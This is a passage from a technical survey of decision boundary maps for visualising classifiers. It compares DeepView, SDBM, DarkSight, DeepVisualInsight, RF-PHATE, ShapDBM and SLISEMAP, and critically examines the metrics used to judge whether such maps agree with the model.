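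The usual reply is that showing how a classifier generalises requires inputs outside the data. In *Image-based Visualization of Classifier Decision Boundaries*, Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea consider what a classifier does between the labelled samples the most important question a scatter plot leaves open. Colouring only the positions of known images could not answer it. This justifies using new inputs, but it does not show that a particular blend resembles any input the model will receive.

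A blended image can reveal a classifier's mistake only if the image has a correct label. DeepView's CIFAR-10 picture contains a small pocket of the car colour inside the ship zone. Schulz and colleagues reconstructed images from positions across the pocket. They all looked like ships to a person, but the predicted class went from ship to car and back, so the car predictions were mistakes. If the images had looked half like a ship and half like a car, neither prediction would have been a mistake.

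To check this, an analyst has to look at the reconstructed image before interpreting its colour. The *UnProjection* software shows the image for the point under the mouse pointer in less than 10 milliseconds. Espadoto and colleagues use it to explore the space between a 0 and a 6, and describe the images there as potential hypotheses for an analyst to investigate.

An unrecognisable blend can still show how a model reacts to unfamiliar inputs, but it is weak evidence about the errors the model will make on ordinary photographs. The area of a zone also does not measure how common such inputs are, because the grid samples the plot evenly and real images are not evenly spread across it.

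### Strong and pale colours

The hue of a pixel in DeepView shows the predicted class, and the strength of the colour shows how certain the model is. DeepView measures certainty by the entropy of the class probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. With ten classes the maximum is 2.30. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69. If one class has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.79. The highest probability is the same in both cases, but the second pixel is paler because the model is undecided among more classes.

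The 2015 method also accepts classifiers without probabilities. For a support vector machine, it draws contours of the distance from the decision boundary.

A prediction shown in a strong colour can still be unreliable. Networks can be confident about images of noise, as the MNIST experiment with the Fisher matrix showed, and they can also be confident about a blend.

Other maps use colour strength to show other things. Rodrigues and colleagues take several inputs for each pixel and use saturation to show the share that belong to the most common class. In one map from *UnProjection*, colour strength shows how far nine classifiers agree. *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019) uses brightness to show the estimated distance to the decision boundary in the input space. Its maps are bright near a boundary and dark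 deep inside a zone, whereas dark areas in Wang and Telea's maps show where the model has low confidence.

### A layout that ignores the classifier

The decision boundary maps of Rodrigues, Hirata and Telea start from an ordinary projection, such as t-SNE. An inverse projection then reconstructs an input for every pixel, and the classifier labels these inputs to colour the map. The maps first used iLAMP as the inverse projection, and the 2019 version uses NNinv. The projection depends only on the data, and NNinv depends only on the data and their projected positions, so replacing the classifier changes the colours but not the position of any dot or the input behind any pixel.

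This makes models easy to compare. Rodrigues and colleagues mapped three classifiers of outdoor images, with accuracies of 87%, 89% and 95%, on the same dots, so any difference between the maps had to come from the classifiers. They also mapped a network at four stages of its training on MNIST, as its accuracy rose from 40% to 95%, and saw the boundaries settle. DeepView would calculate a new layout for each model, so a dot could move even if its prediction stayed the same.

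However, the positions contain no information about the classifier, so the projection can scatter images that the model treats alike, as happened with the SVHN house numbers.

Small islands of colour are therefore hard to interpret. Rodrigues and colleagues give three possible explanations: the projection has misplaced a point, similar inputs really belong to different classes, or the classifier has made a mistake. Marking the misclassified data points helps identify the third case, but requires true labels.

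The researchers also remove the 15 to 20% of points whose neighbours in the picture least match their neighbours in the data. This clears away many islands and smooths the boundaries. It may also remove unusual inputs, which are often the ones worth inspecting.

Wang and Telea prefer layouts that do not depend on the classifier. They tested six kinds of map on three measurements of iris flowers, few enough that they could draw the true decision boundaries for comparison. DeepView showed complicated boundaries even for logistic regression, whose boundary is flat. Wang and Telea (2024) found in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* that every decision map shows only a surface through the input space. DeepView's surface bends to pass close to the data points, so it can cross a flat boundary several times.

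A discriminative projection has little to improve with only three measurements, so this test cannot show which kind of map is better for photographs. But it shows that a jagged boundary in a DeepView picture can come from the inverse projection, even when the model's own boundary is smooth.

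## Other ways to put the model into the picture

DeepView uses the classifier to compute the distances between points, while the maps of Rodrigues and colleagues use it only to colour the pixels. Researchers have also built projections from a model's predictions, internal activity and explanations. The pictures look alike, with clusters of dots on coloured zones, but closeness between two dots means something different in each.

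### An autoencoder that also classifies

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. If the middle layer has two units, their values can be used as coordinates in the plane. The first half of the network is then a projection, and the second half is an inverse projection.

Plain autoencoders tend to separate clusters poorly. In 2021, Espadoto, Hirata and Telea, in *Self-supervised Dimensionality Reduction with Neural Networks and Pseudo-labeling*, gave the network a second task, which is to predict a class label. Training minimises the sum

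$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + L_{\text{classification}}.$$

Both outputs come after the middle layer, so the network has to recover the label from the two coordinates alone, which pushes inputs with different labels apart. The labels can be the true ones or the output of a clustering algorithm. This separation makes the picture somewhat less accurate in showing which inputs are neighbours. On artificial data with five clusters in 100 dimensions, the researchers measured the extent to which neighbours in the picture were also neighbours in the data, with 1 as a perfect score. Their network scored 0.910 with cluster labels, compared with 0.923 for a plain autoencoder and 0.937 for t-SNE.

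Supervised decision boundary maps (*SDBM*; Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) use this network to visualise classifiers. The method trains the network on the data with their true labels, then runs the classifier on the input reconstructed for each pixel. The layout doesn't depend on the classifier's outputs, so a mistaken prediction can change only the colour beneath a dot. The network doesn't require true labels, though, so training it on the classifier's predictions instead would give a layout that follows the model.

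SDBM's maps are smoother than the older method's. For ten classes of clothing, the older method produced maps so noisy that the zones were hard to make out, even for logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat, while SDBM showed a few connected zones. The two methods differ in both the projection and its inverse, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. SDBM was also faster, taking about 7 seconds to produce a 300 by 300 pixel map for 500-dimensional data, while the older method took about 5 minutes. But *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (2023) points out that users can no longer choose a projection they know suits their data.

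Like the older maps, SDBM suits side-by-side comparisons of classifiers. Oliveira and colleagues mapped four classifiers of news reports and found a corner of the map with no training examples. Three of the classifiers had low confidence there, but the fourth, a support vector machine, had high confidence. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the support vector machine was probably wrong there. Its predictions could still be right, but no training data in that corner support its high confidence.

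### Compressing the probabilities

DarkSight uses nothing but the model's predictions. Xu, Park and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Interpreting Deep Classifier by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge*. "Dark knowledge" refers to the small probabilities that a network gives to classes it does not choose, such as a slight chance that a 4 is a 9. The method looks for dot positions $y_i$ from which a very simple classifier $q$ can reproduce the network's probabilities:

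$$\min_{y_1,\dots,y_N,\;q}\;\sum_i D\big(p(x_i),\,q(y_i)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, made symmetric by adding both directions. The algorithm adjusts the positions and the simple classifier together.

Colouring the background requires no inverse projection, since $q$ gives class probabilities at every position in the plane. This avoids the blended images of the previous section, but the colours show $q$'s probabilities, which match the network's only as closely as $q$ was fitted to them. For ten classes, a prediction has nine independent numbers and a position has two, so the fit cannot be exact for every possible prediction.

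DarkSight doesn't use the inputs or what lies between them, so two inputs with identical probabilities have the same best position. DeepView's distance prevents this collapse. In DarkSight the collapse is intended, because each dot's position summarises one prediction.

### Following a network through training

*DeepVisualInsight* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) draws a network at successive stages of its training. It takes as input the network's internal representation of each image, the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores. The network tested was a ResNet18, which represents each image by 512 numbers.

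The method first makes examples on the decision boundary. It takes two images that the network puts in different classes, blends them, and adjusts the proportions by bisection until the top two class scores are nearly equal. If the scores are nearly equal along a hundredth of the line between the images, this takes about seven runs of the network. Yang and colleagues added one boundary example for every ten data points.

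An autoencoder then learns positions for all these points. Its loss has three parts:

- A UMAP loss keeps neighbours together. It covers pairs of images, pairs of boundary examples, and pairs with one of each, so an image near the boundary should stay near it in the picture.
- A reconstruction loss gives more weight to the internal numbers that most affect the top two class scores.
- A continuity loss limits how much the autoencoder changes from one stage of training to the next, more strictly when the images have kept their neighbours.

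The weighting in the second part resembles that of the 2015 inverse projection but has an advantage where the network is confident. The Fisher matrix is almost zero there, whereas the gradients of a ResNet18's scores do not shrink, because the scores depend linearly on the 512 numbers. The linear last layer also makes the boundary between any two classes flat in this space, so any curve in that boundary in the picture comes from the projection.

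DeepVisualInsight took 20 seconds to build the picture for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while DeepView took 1,305. It also kept more neighbours and more predictions on images outside the fitted set. Its loss rewards both properties, so this result is stronger evidence that the training works than that the picture is better for every purpose. The continuity loss helped little on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between how many neighbours an image kept and how far its dot moved, which should be strongly negative. The correlation was −0.463 with the continuity loss and −0.453 for a UMAP network that simply started each stage from the previous one.

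In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. Dots with correct labels moved into the zone of their label within the first few passes through the data. Mislabelled dots stayed in the zone of their original class until well into training, when some moved to the zone of their wrong label. This late move is a clue that the label may be wrong, but a picture of the finished network would show only where the dots ended up.

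They also followed a network while it learned to resist adversarial images. Its accuracy rose from 51.3% to 68.8% on these images but fell from 92.3% to 89.9% on ordinary test images. In the pictures, one test image of a cat moves towards the dog zone as the network learns to classify ten neighbouring adversarial images as dogs. This is a single selected image, but it suggests how the network loses accuracy on ordinary images.

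### Counting shared leaves

A random forest predicts by a vote of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the training data. Each tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests to an end point called a leaf. Two inputs are similar under the forest if they often reach the same leaf. Visualisation was one of the first uses of this similarity, according to *Random Forest-Supervised Manifold Alignment* (2024).

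The version in current use, RF-GAP, makes the similarity agree with the forest's predictions. Each tree's sample is drawn with replacement, so it contains some examples several times and leaves others out. For an example $x_i$, let $S_i$ be the trees that left it out. Aumon, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning*, give the similarity as

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{t\in S_i}\frac{c_j(t)\;I_{ij}(t)}{|M_i(t)|},$$

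where $c_j(t)$ is the number of times tree $t$'s sample contains $x_j$, $I_{ij}(t)$ is 1 if both examples reach the same leaf and 0 otherwise, and $|M_i(t)|$ is the number of sampled examples in that leaf, counting repeats.

Suppose three trees in a forest were trained without a certain turtle. In the first tree, it shares a leaf with female A, sampled twice, and female B, sampled once. In the second it shares a leaf only with A, and in the third only with male C. Its similarity to A is (⅔ + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.56, compared with 0.11 to B and 0.33 to C. Its similarities to the two females add up to two thirds, the same as the share of these trees that predict female. *Random-Forest-Induced Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Learning* (2026) describes this match with the forest's predictions on left-out examples as exact.

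Rhodes and colleagues compared several projections for plotting the similarities and chose PHATE. It treats the similarities as the probabilities of a random walk from example to example and uses where the walk leads after many steps. Multidimensional scaling, which aims to reproduce all pairwise distances, lost the overall arrangement of high-dimensional data. Isomap kept more of it but did not remove enough noise.

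The combination, called RF-PHATE, could not place new examples in the picture. *Enhancing Supervised Visualization through Autoencoder and Random Forest Proximities for Out-of-Sample Extension* (2024) tested five autoencoders as a remedy, and Aumon and colleagues developed the idea into RF-AE. This autoencoder takes a list of an example's similarities to the training data and learns to reproduce it, while keeping each dot close to its RF-PHATE position. A new example needs no label, because running it through the trees produces the list.

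However, RF-AE reconstructs similarities rather than inputs, so it provides no inputs to run the forest on at positions between the plotted points. *Autoencoding Random Forests* (Vu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) presents decoders that use the trees' tests to map a position back to an input. With such a decoder, one could draw a decision map for a forest. For a neural network, one would first have to train a forest to imitate it, and the picture would then show the tests that the forest uses.

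### Projecting Shapley values

ShapDBM, the method of Watkin and colleagues, replaces each image with an explanation of its prediction. The explanation consists of Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a model's output among the input numbers. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is added to a set of other pixels, taken over the possible sets. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^236 such sets, so programs approximate the average. ShapDBM does this with DeepExplainer, which is made for neural networks.

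The turtle classifier is simple enough that we can compute its Shapley values exactly. We replace a missing measurement with a typical value, 125 millimetres for length or 95 for width. A shell with both typical values has a score $z$ of 0. For the 130 by 100 shell, length and width each contribute 0.5 to the score of 1. For the 140 by 90 shell, length contributes 1.5 and width −0.5, so the score is also 1. The Fisher distance between the two shells is zero, but their Shapley values are 1.41 apart because length and width contribute different amounts to the same score.

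Shapley values do not remove every difference that leaves the prediction unchanged. In a linear model, each Shapley value is a constant times the measurement's difference from its typical value, so the picture would be an ordinary one with rescaled axes. Only measurements that the model ignores would disappear. For example, if a score is the first pixel minus the second, brightening both by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged but shifts their Shapley values by 0.1 and −0.1.

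ShapDBM computes a Shapley value for every pixel of every image and projects these values with t-SNE. Because the classifier cannot run on Shapley values, NNinv then learns to turn the projected positions back into images. ShapDBM colours the map in the same way as other decision maps.

Watkin and colleagues compared these maps with ordinary ones, which differ only in that t-SNE projects the images themselves. Their map accuracy uses predicted labels, so it is the same as round-trip agreement. They chose CIFAR-4, which contains the aeroplanes, cats, deer and ships of CIFAR-10, after maps of all ten classes stayed below 20% accuracy.

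| Data set | Network's accuracy | Agreement, ordinary map | Agreement, ShapDBM | Hours to compute Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 16 |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% | 21 |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% | 5 |

(The paper's text gives 95.8% for the ordinary MNIST map, where its table has 96.8%.)

The improvement on the SVHN house numbers is large. It was also large on a subset of 10,000 images, where ShapDBM scored 86.2% and the ordinary map 28.7%, in a run that took about three hours. But SVHN is the only one of the three data sets on which ShapDBM did better. MNIST digits all have the same colours on the same black background, so there was little irrelevant variation to degrade the ordinary map. The ShapDBM map of MNIST has large areas coloured as 8 between the clusters, and only 76% of the images predicted as 3 lie in a zone for 3.

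On CIFAR-4, the inverse projection is the weak point. The ShapDBM dots separate deer from cats more clearly than the ordinary ones, and the aeroplanes form a large cluster, but there is no aeroplane zone under it. The reconstructed images do not resemble the originals, apart from a faint shape in some of the deer. This difficulty is built into the method because the layout groups images by the evidence the network uses, so an image's position may contain little information about the rest of the image.

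Watkin and colleagues say this is not a problem, because a decision map should show the classifier's behaviour and not the data, and images further from the data show more of that behaviour. The CIFAR-4 map is a good argument against this. The network classifies 89.9% of the images correctly, yet only 16% of those it classifies as aeroplanes lie in an aeroplane zone, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it hardly recognises aeroplanes. The map does show how the network responds to unrecognisable images, but few people use a decision map for that purpose.

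### Acting on a split class

In the SVHN map, the digits 3 and 7 each have several separate zones. Watkin and colleagues looked at the images in these zones and found that brightness explained the split. The 7s divide into bright digits on dark backgrounds and dark digits on bright ones, and the 3s have a third zone for grey. Rauber and colleagues had used the network's internal activity and seen a split between light and dark in most digits. Watkin and colleagues think overlapping dots misled Rauber's group, though the two pictures also come from different data, so they need not agree.

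Watkin and colleagues then used an edge filter to replace the images of 3s and 7s with outlines, and trained a network on the result. Accuracy rose by 1.3%, twice the 0.65% that Rauber and colleagues gained by filtering every digit. This is the best evidence that a ShapDBM map can lead to a better model, but choosing which images to filter requires knowing their labels. If the test images were filtered the same way, an outline would by itself identify the digit as a 3 or a 7, which could explain the gain. A fair test would filter every image, or choose the images without using their labels.

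The dots show a broad band of 3s beside the 1s, but on the map the zone for 1 cuts into this band. Watkin and colleagues trust the map and call the dots misleading, but this is also open to doubt. By their own measurements, 22% of the images in the zone for 1 have a different predicted class. The zone is too large, so the dots may be more accurate here.

### The same answer or the same reasons

Watkin and colleagues expect images that the model treats alike to have similar Shapley values. The two turtle shells show that this depends on what "alike" means. *SLISEMAP* (Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki, 2022) takes the idea of shared reasons furthest, placing inputs together when one simple model can explain the predictions for all of them.

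Every input $x_i$ gets a dot and a simple model $g_i$ of its own, such as a logistic regression. Let $L_{ij}$ be the error of $g_i$ when it predicts the output of the model under study at $x_j$. The algorithm chooses the dots and the simple models together to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,L_{ij}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{-D_{ik}}},$$

plus a penalty on complicated simple models. $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two dots, so each simple model has to work well mainly for its neighbours. The user fixes the overall size of the picture. If it is very small, a single model has to explain everything, and if it is very large, every input gets its own explanation. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on this setting.

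In the first SLISEMAP example, 99 inputs consist of four random numbers each, and the model returns the largest of the first three. SLISEMAP draws three clusters, one for each number that can be the largest. The outputs have the same distribution in all three clusters, so a picture based on outputs would not have separated them. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s, SLISEMAP draws roughly four clusters, each with its own set of decisive pixels. In one cluster, the evidence is mainly the lower curve of the 3. A 2 and a 3 can be neighbours because the same pixels decide how both are classified.

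The turtle classifier brings out how differently these methods arrange the same predictions:

| Basis of the picture | Shells of 130 by 100 and 140 by 90 (both 0.73 female) | Shells of 130 by 100 and 115 by 90 (0.73 and 0.18 female) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities (DarkSight) | Same best position | Different positions |
| Fisher distance | 0 | 1.17 |
| Shapley values (ShapDBM) | 1.41 apart | 1.80 apart |
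| Simple local models (SLISEMAP) | One rule fits both | One rule fits both |

DarkSight places inputs together because they get the same answer, while SLISEMAP groups inputs that follow the same rule, even though their answers may differ. A random forest's similarities are close to SLISEMAP's, since inputs in the same leaf have passed the same tests, but those inputs also share that tree's answer. DeepVisualInsight groups images that the network represents similarly. Such images usually get the same answer, but the 512 numbers that represent each one do not come with a meaning that a person could call a reason. SDBM's layout depends on the inputs and their true labels, so it groups inputs by neither the model's answers nor its reasons.

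The difference matters when a model makes correct predictions for a bad reason. Suppose a network recognises ships by their hulls in some photographs and by the surrounding water in others, with equal confidence. DarkSight would put all of these photographs in one place. ShapDBM or SLISEMAP could separate the two groups, and an analyst looking at the second might notice that the network relies on water.

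The reasons in such a picture are still approximations. Björklund and colleagues point out that several simple models can explain the same prediction about equally well. If two of the three numbers in their first example tie for the largest, the input fits equally well in two clusters. A simple model can also match a network's outputs while relying on different pixels. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) train networks to imitate finished projections and give the same warning about their imitations. To check a suspicion about water, an analyst would have to edit the water out of the photographs and run the network again.

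## Testing whether the picture agrees with the model

Before retraining a model because of a pattern in a picture, an analyst needs to know whether the pattern comes from the model or from the drawing. Several measures help with this, but most are computed only at the data points, which cover a small part of the picture, and a bad map can score well on any one measure.

### Scores at the data points

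Nearest-neighbour consistency tests the positions of the dots and ignores the background. It is the share of data points whose predicted class matches the majority among the five nearest dots:

$$\frac1N\,\Big|\big\{\,i : \operatorname{majority}\{c(x_j) : j\in N_5(i)\} = c(x_i)\,\big\}\Big|.$$

Here $N_5(i)$ contains the five dots nearest to dot $i$, excluding $i$ itself. A low value means that the projection has mixed inputs to which the model gives different classes. A high value doesn't rule out misleading gaps between clusters, because the formula uses the layout only to find each dot's nearest neighbours. This gap in the test matters because t-SNE and UMAP "can introduce misleading visual artifacts", as Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) warn in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*.

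Round-trip agreement tests the background at the plotted points. On the points used to fit the inverse projection, it mostly measures how closely the fit reproduces them. Held-out points are new only to the inverse projection, because a discriminative projection has already used the model's output to place them.

A picture can also agree with the model and still have the wrong shape, as the three stacked clusters showed. The correlation of certainty did not detect this error either, since it was 0.98 for both the self-organising map, which split a cluster, and the correct t-SNE picture. Schulz and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that they had not evaluated the topology of the class boundaries or the size of the margin.

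Map accuracy compares the background with the true label $t_i$ instead of the prediction:

$$c\left(P^{-1}(P(x_i))\right) = t_i.$$

Map accuracy mixes the model's errors with the map's, so a perfect map of a classifier that is right 60% of the time has a map accuracy of 60%. The score is more useful alongside the others. *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) maps a support vector machine that infers the type of mineral deposit from trace elements in pyrite. On test data, the classifier's accuracy was 91%, map accuracy was 88% and round-trip agreement was 90%. Wang concludes that such maps can accurately predict how a classifier works.

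Together, the three figures give a less reassuring result. Of 100 test samples, the classifier gets 91 right and 9 wrong. Let $k$ be the number of misclassified samples whose background shows the true class.

- The background matches both the prediction and the truth for $88-k$ samples.
- Of the 91 correctly classified samples, $3+k$ therefore lie on the wrong colour.
- There are ten disagreements in all, so the other $7-k$ are among the 9 misclassified samples.

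Since $k$ cannot exceed $7-k$, it is at most 3. Between 4 and 7 of the 9 misclassified samples therefore lie on a colour that doesn't match the model's prediction, compared with 3 to 6 of the 91 others. Rounding in the published figures could shift these counts a little. The map is less reliable for the misclassified samples, which are the ones an analyst most wants to inspect. This is probably because many of them lie close to a boundary, where a small reconstruction error changes the class.

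The remedy is to take each dot's prediction from the model rather than the background. DeepView does this for misclassified images, which it marks with crosses. Roberts and colleagues also draw a larger circle around every dot whose prediction differs from the background.

### Scores where there are no data

At most positions on the map, there is no original input to compare with the reconstructed one. Because this ground truth is missing, *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections* (2025) looks at how fast the inverse projection changes. Other measures test whether the map is consistent with itself, and Wang, Machado and Telea define two of them in *Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models*.

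For agreement at pixels without data, start from the input $x = P^{-1}(y)$ behind a pixel $y$, project it and bring it back. The score is the share of pixels for which

$$c\left(P^{-1}(P(x))\right) = c(x).$$

A failure means the projection would place the pixel's own input on a differently coloured part of the map. The measure works only with projections that can place new inputs, which standard t-SNE cannot do.

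Class stability measures how many times, up to ten, this round trip can be repeated before a pixel's class changes. A pixel that keeps its class for four trips scores 0.4, and the map's stability is the average over all pixels. The measure matters when an analyst adds reconstructed inputs to the training data and projects them again, because errors can accumulate over successive trips.

The gradient of the inverse projection is the rate at which the reconstructed input changes from pixel to pixel:

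$$G(y) = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lVert P^{-1}(y_{\text{right}})-P^{-1}(y_{\text{left}})\rVert^2 + \lVert P^{-1}(y_{\text{up}})-P^{-1}(y_{\text{down}})\rVert^2}.$$

If the turtle shells one pixel to the left and one pixel to the right differ by 6 millimetres in length and 8 in width, they are 10 millimetres apart. They are also two pixels apart, so with no vertical change the gradient is 5 millimetres per pixel. Where the gradient is large, adjacent pixels correspond to distant inputs, and the map may omit a whole decision zone between them.

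Some gradient is unavoidable, though. If two clusters are 20 units apart in the input space and 100 pixels apart in the picture, the input has to change by at least 0.2 units per pixel on average between them. The inverse projection can spread this change evenly or concentrate it in a narrow strip.

A useless map can pass all three of these tests. Suppose the inverse projection returns the same turtle shell at every position. Agreement at pixels is then 100%, stability is 1 and the gradient is zero, but the whole picture has one colour. Round-trip agreement at the data points reveals the problem, because it would be only 10% with ten equally common classes.

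### DeepView's scores

Schulz and colleagues evaluated DeepView on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that classified 91.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and on the four-layer network for Fashion-MNIST. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour consistency, ordinary distance | 18.3 | 66.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour consistency, DeepView's distance | 96.3 | 94.8 |
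| Round-trip agreement, fitted points | 99.5 | 98.6 |
| Round-trip agreement, held-out points | 83.3 | 95.0 |

The 99.5% score is nearly automatic, because DeepView chooses its reference points to make the inverse projection return the fitted images. Schulz and colleagues also tuned the blending constant $a$ on this score. They correctly conclude that the picture is very accurate at the given data points, but the score is little evidence that the background between them is accurate.

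The 83.3% for held-out images is more informative. Schulz and colleagues used 70% of the data for fitting, and the published percentages match a split of the 300 CIFAR-10 images into 210 and 90. With that split, the background agreed with the model for 209 of the 210 fitted images and 75 of the 90 held-out images. The held-out figure is considerably uncertain because it rests on only 90 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 90%. The interval for Fashion-MNIST is about 91% to 97%.

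On CIFAR-10 the background therefore differs from the model's prediction for about one held-out image in six, while the model is wrong for about one in twelve. A reader who took the background colour as the prediction would attribute many of the map's errors to the network. The held-out images are ordinary photographs, so this score doesn't test positions where no photograph would land, such as the wide gaps between clusters. Schulz and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a test of areas without data.

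The table also shows that high agreement is not enough. Suppose someone coloured each position by the majority prediction of the five nearest dots, without running the classifier on any new input. The nearest-neighbour consistency is this simple map's agreement with dots left out one at a time. The map would score 96.3% on CIFAR-10, well above DeepView's 83.3%, and 94.8% on Fashion-MNIST, about the same as DeepView's 95.0%. But it could never show a pocket of the car class among images all classified as ships. The reason for running the classifier between the dots is to find places where its prediction differs from the majority prediction of the nearest dots, and finding them does not raise the agreement score.

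### What the 96.3% proves

DeepView computes the positions of the dots from the model's outputs, and nearest-neighbour consistency measures how well those positions match the same model's predictions. A picture that collapsed each class to a single point would score 100%, but it would not show which classes the model confuses or which images lie near a boundary.

The comparison with 18.3% is also uneven. The ordinary projection had no information about the model, so the difference of 78 percentage points isn't evidence of a gain in accuracy about the model. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%, so 18.3% does indicate that UMAP with ordinary distance arranges photographs in a way that has little to do with the network's predictions.

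The 96.3% is still a useful check that DeepView did what its designers intended. With a mixing weight of 0.65, the input distance makes up a large share of DeepView's distance, and UMAP has to fit ten classes into a plane. Either could have blurred the classes, but the score shows that neither blurred them much.

Schulz and colleagues also required this score to be high when they chose the mixing weight, so the 96.3% is not independent evidence for the weight they chose. The resulting bias may be small, because they did not simply take the weight with the best score.

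Round-trip agreement has a milder form of the same problem. For classifiers on top of unchanged BERT, Roberts and colleagues found that the background disagreed with the model for 31% of the sentences at $\lambda=1$, 3% at $\lambda=0.8$ and 0.3% at $\lambda=0.2$. Grouping the dots by class makes the background easier to colour correctly. For the fine-tuned models, the average disagreement was at most 1% at every setting, so the score did not help in choosing one.

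The usual tests of a projection count how many of a point's nearest neighbours in the data remain its neighbours in the picture. Roberts and colleagues reject these tests for discriminative projections because they normally rely on ordinary distance. Counting neighbours under DeepView's own distance instead would test whether UMAP had preserved the distances it was given, but not whether those distances were right.

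The precision measure of van der Hoorn and colleagues can help separate these two faults because it uses the neighbour weights calculated before any dot is placed. If the measure uses predicted labels instead of true ones, low precision under ordinary distance would show that the distance caused the 18.3%, while high precision would suggest that the layout did. They pair it with recall, which measures how many of the points with the same label are among a point's neighbours. Recall is necessary because precision tends to rise as the neighbourhood shrinks. For example, a point with a single neighbour of its own class has perfect precision.

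The most direct safeguard is to use data that played no part in the fitting. *Nonlinear Supervised Dimensionality Reduction via Smooth Regular Embeddings* (2017) supports this with a theoretical argument that separating the classes widely on the training data doesn't guarantee good classification of new data, and that too much separation can make the mapping between the points irregular. Of DeepView's published scores, held-out agreement comes closest to this safeguard, because it tests the inverse projection on images outside the fit and Schulz and colleagues report no tuning on it.

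### Three methods on four data sets

The main outside test of DeepView is a 2023 study in which Wang, Machado and Telea compared it with SDBM and with decision boundary maps that use UMAP as the projection and NNinv as its inverse. Telea had helped to develop the decision boundary maps and the autoencoder behind SDBM, so the test was not independent of the competing methods' developers. The researchers used each method to visualise four classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest of 200 trees, a neural network with three hidden layers and a support vector machine. They trained each classifier on 5,000 samples from each data set.

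| Data set | Classes | Numbers per input | Best scores overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (activity from smartphone sensors) | 6 | 561 | SDBM and DeepView, about equal |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 784 | Decision boundary maps |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 784 | SDBM |
| Reuters (news reports) | 6 | 5,000 | DeepView |

No method was best on every dataset. The decision boundary maps use no class information, yet they were best on MNIST, though they failed on Reuters. In the ShapDBM tests, basing the layout on the model also did not improve results on MNIST. Harder data may still need a layout guided by class information or the model.

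Fashion-MNIST shows why scores at the data points are not enough. On this data set, DeepView did about as well as SDBM on map accuracy and round-trip agreement, but much worse on agreement at pixels and on stability. An artificial data set with five well-separated groups in 100 dimensions gave a clearer example. All three methods scored 100% at the test points and their maps looked alike at first glance, but DeepView's inverse projection had sudden jumps along lines joining the groups, while the other two methods' inverse projections were smooth.

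DeepView was the least smooth method on the real data too. Its gradient was high near the dots and along lines between clusters. Wang, Machado and Telea divided every gradient value by the largest one found in any of the maps, and DeepView's peaks were so high that nearly every map then appeared smooth. The average gradient therefore hid most of the differences between methods, so a picture of the gradient is more useful here.

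Except on HAR, all three methods put more test images than training images on the wrong colour, and DeepView seemed the most prone to this. Some of the difference arises because the classifiers also do worse on new data. But all three methods visualised the same classifiers, so the extra errors in DeepView's maps must come from the maps themselves. An inverse projection that passes almost exactly through its fitted points would probably behave this way, and DeepView's own drop from 99.5% to 83.3% on CIFAR-10 fits the same pattern.

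DeepView failed to run with support vector machines on the real data because it was too slow. With 5,000 artificial samples of 500 dimensions, it has about 12.5 million pairs of samples to compare, and fitting the projection and its inverse took over 2.7 hours. It also failed at resolutions above 150 by 150 pixels. Wang, Machado and Telea call it impractical for real-world data sets. This is fair for thousands of samples and a slow classifier, but DeepView is still practical for a few hundred samples if the classifier is fast.

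### Near a boundary in the picture and in the data

People often assume that if a dot is close to a boundary in the picture, a small change to the input would change its predicted class. Wang, Machado and Telea tested this with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's prediction. The size of that change estimates the input's distance from the nearest decision boundary. For the turtle of 130 by 100 millimetres, the smallest change removes 5 millimetres from both length and width, so the distance is 7.1 millimetres.

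They computed this distance for the input behind every pixel and coloured the pictures by it. In general, pixels near a drawn boundary corresponded to inputs near a real one, and pixels deep inside a zone to inputs further away. SDBM and DeepView fit this pattern better than the decision boundary maps, which had areas in the middle of some zones where the true distance was small. These areas contained no data points and had low class stability, but an analyst who saw only the class colours would have judged them safe.

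DeepView had wide bands of small distances around its boundaries, while SDBM's were narrow. DeepView expands the gaps between clusters and SDBM compresses them, so the same margin on the page can represent quite different margins in the data. The test supports rough comparisons of position within one picture, but not measuring robustness from distances on the page.

DeepFool requires gradients, and Wang, Machado and Telea used it only with logistic regression, whose boundaries are flat. They judged the match by eye and did not report how strongly the two distances correlate. The match could be worse for a deep network with curved boundaries.

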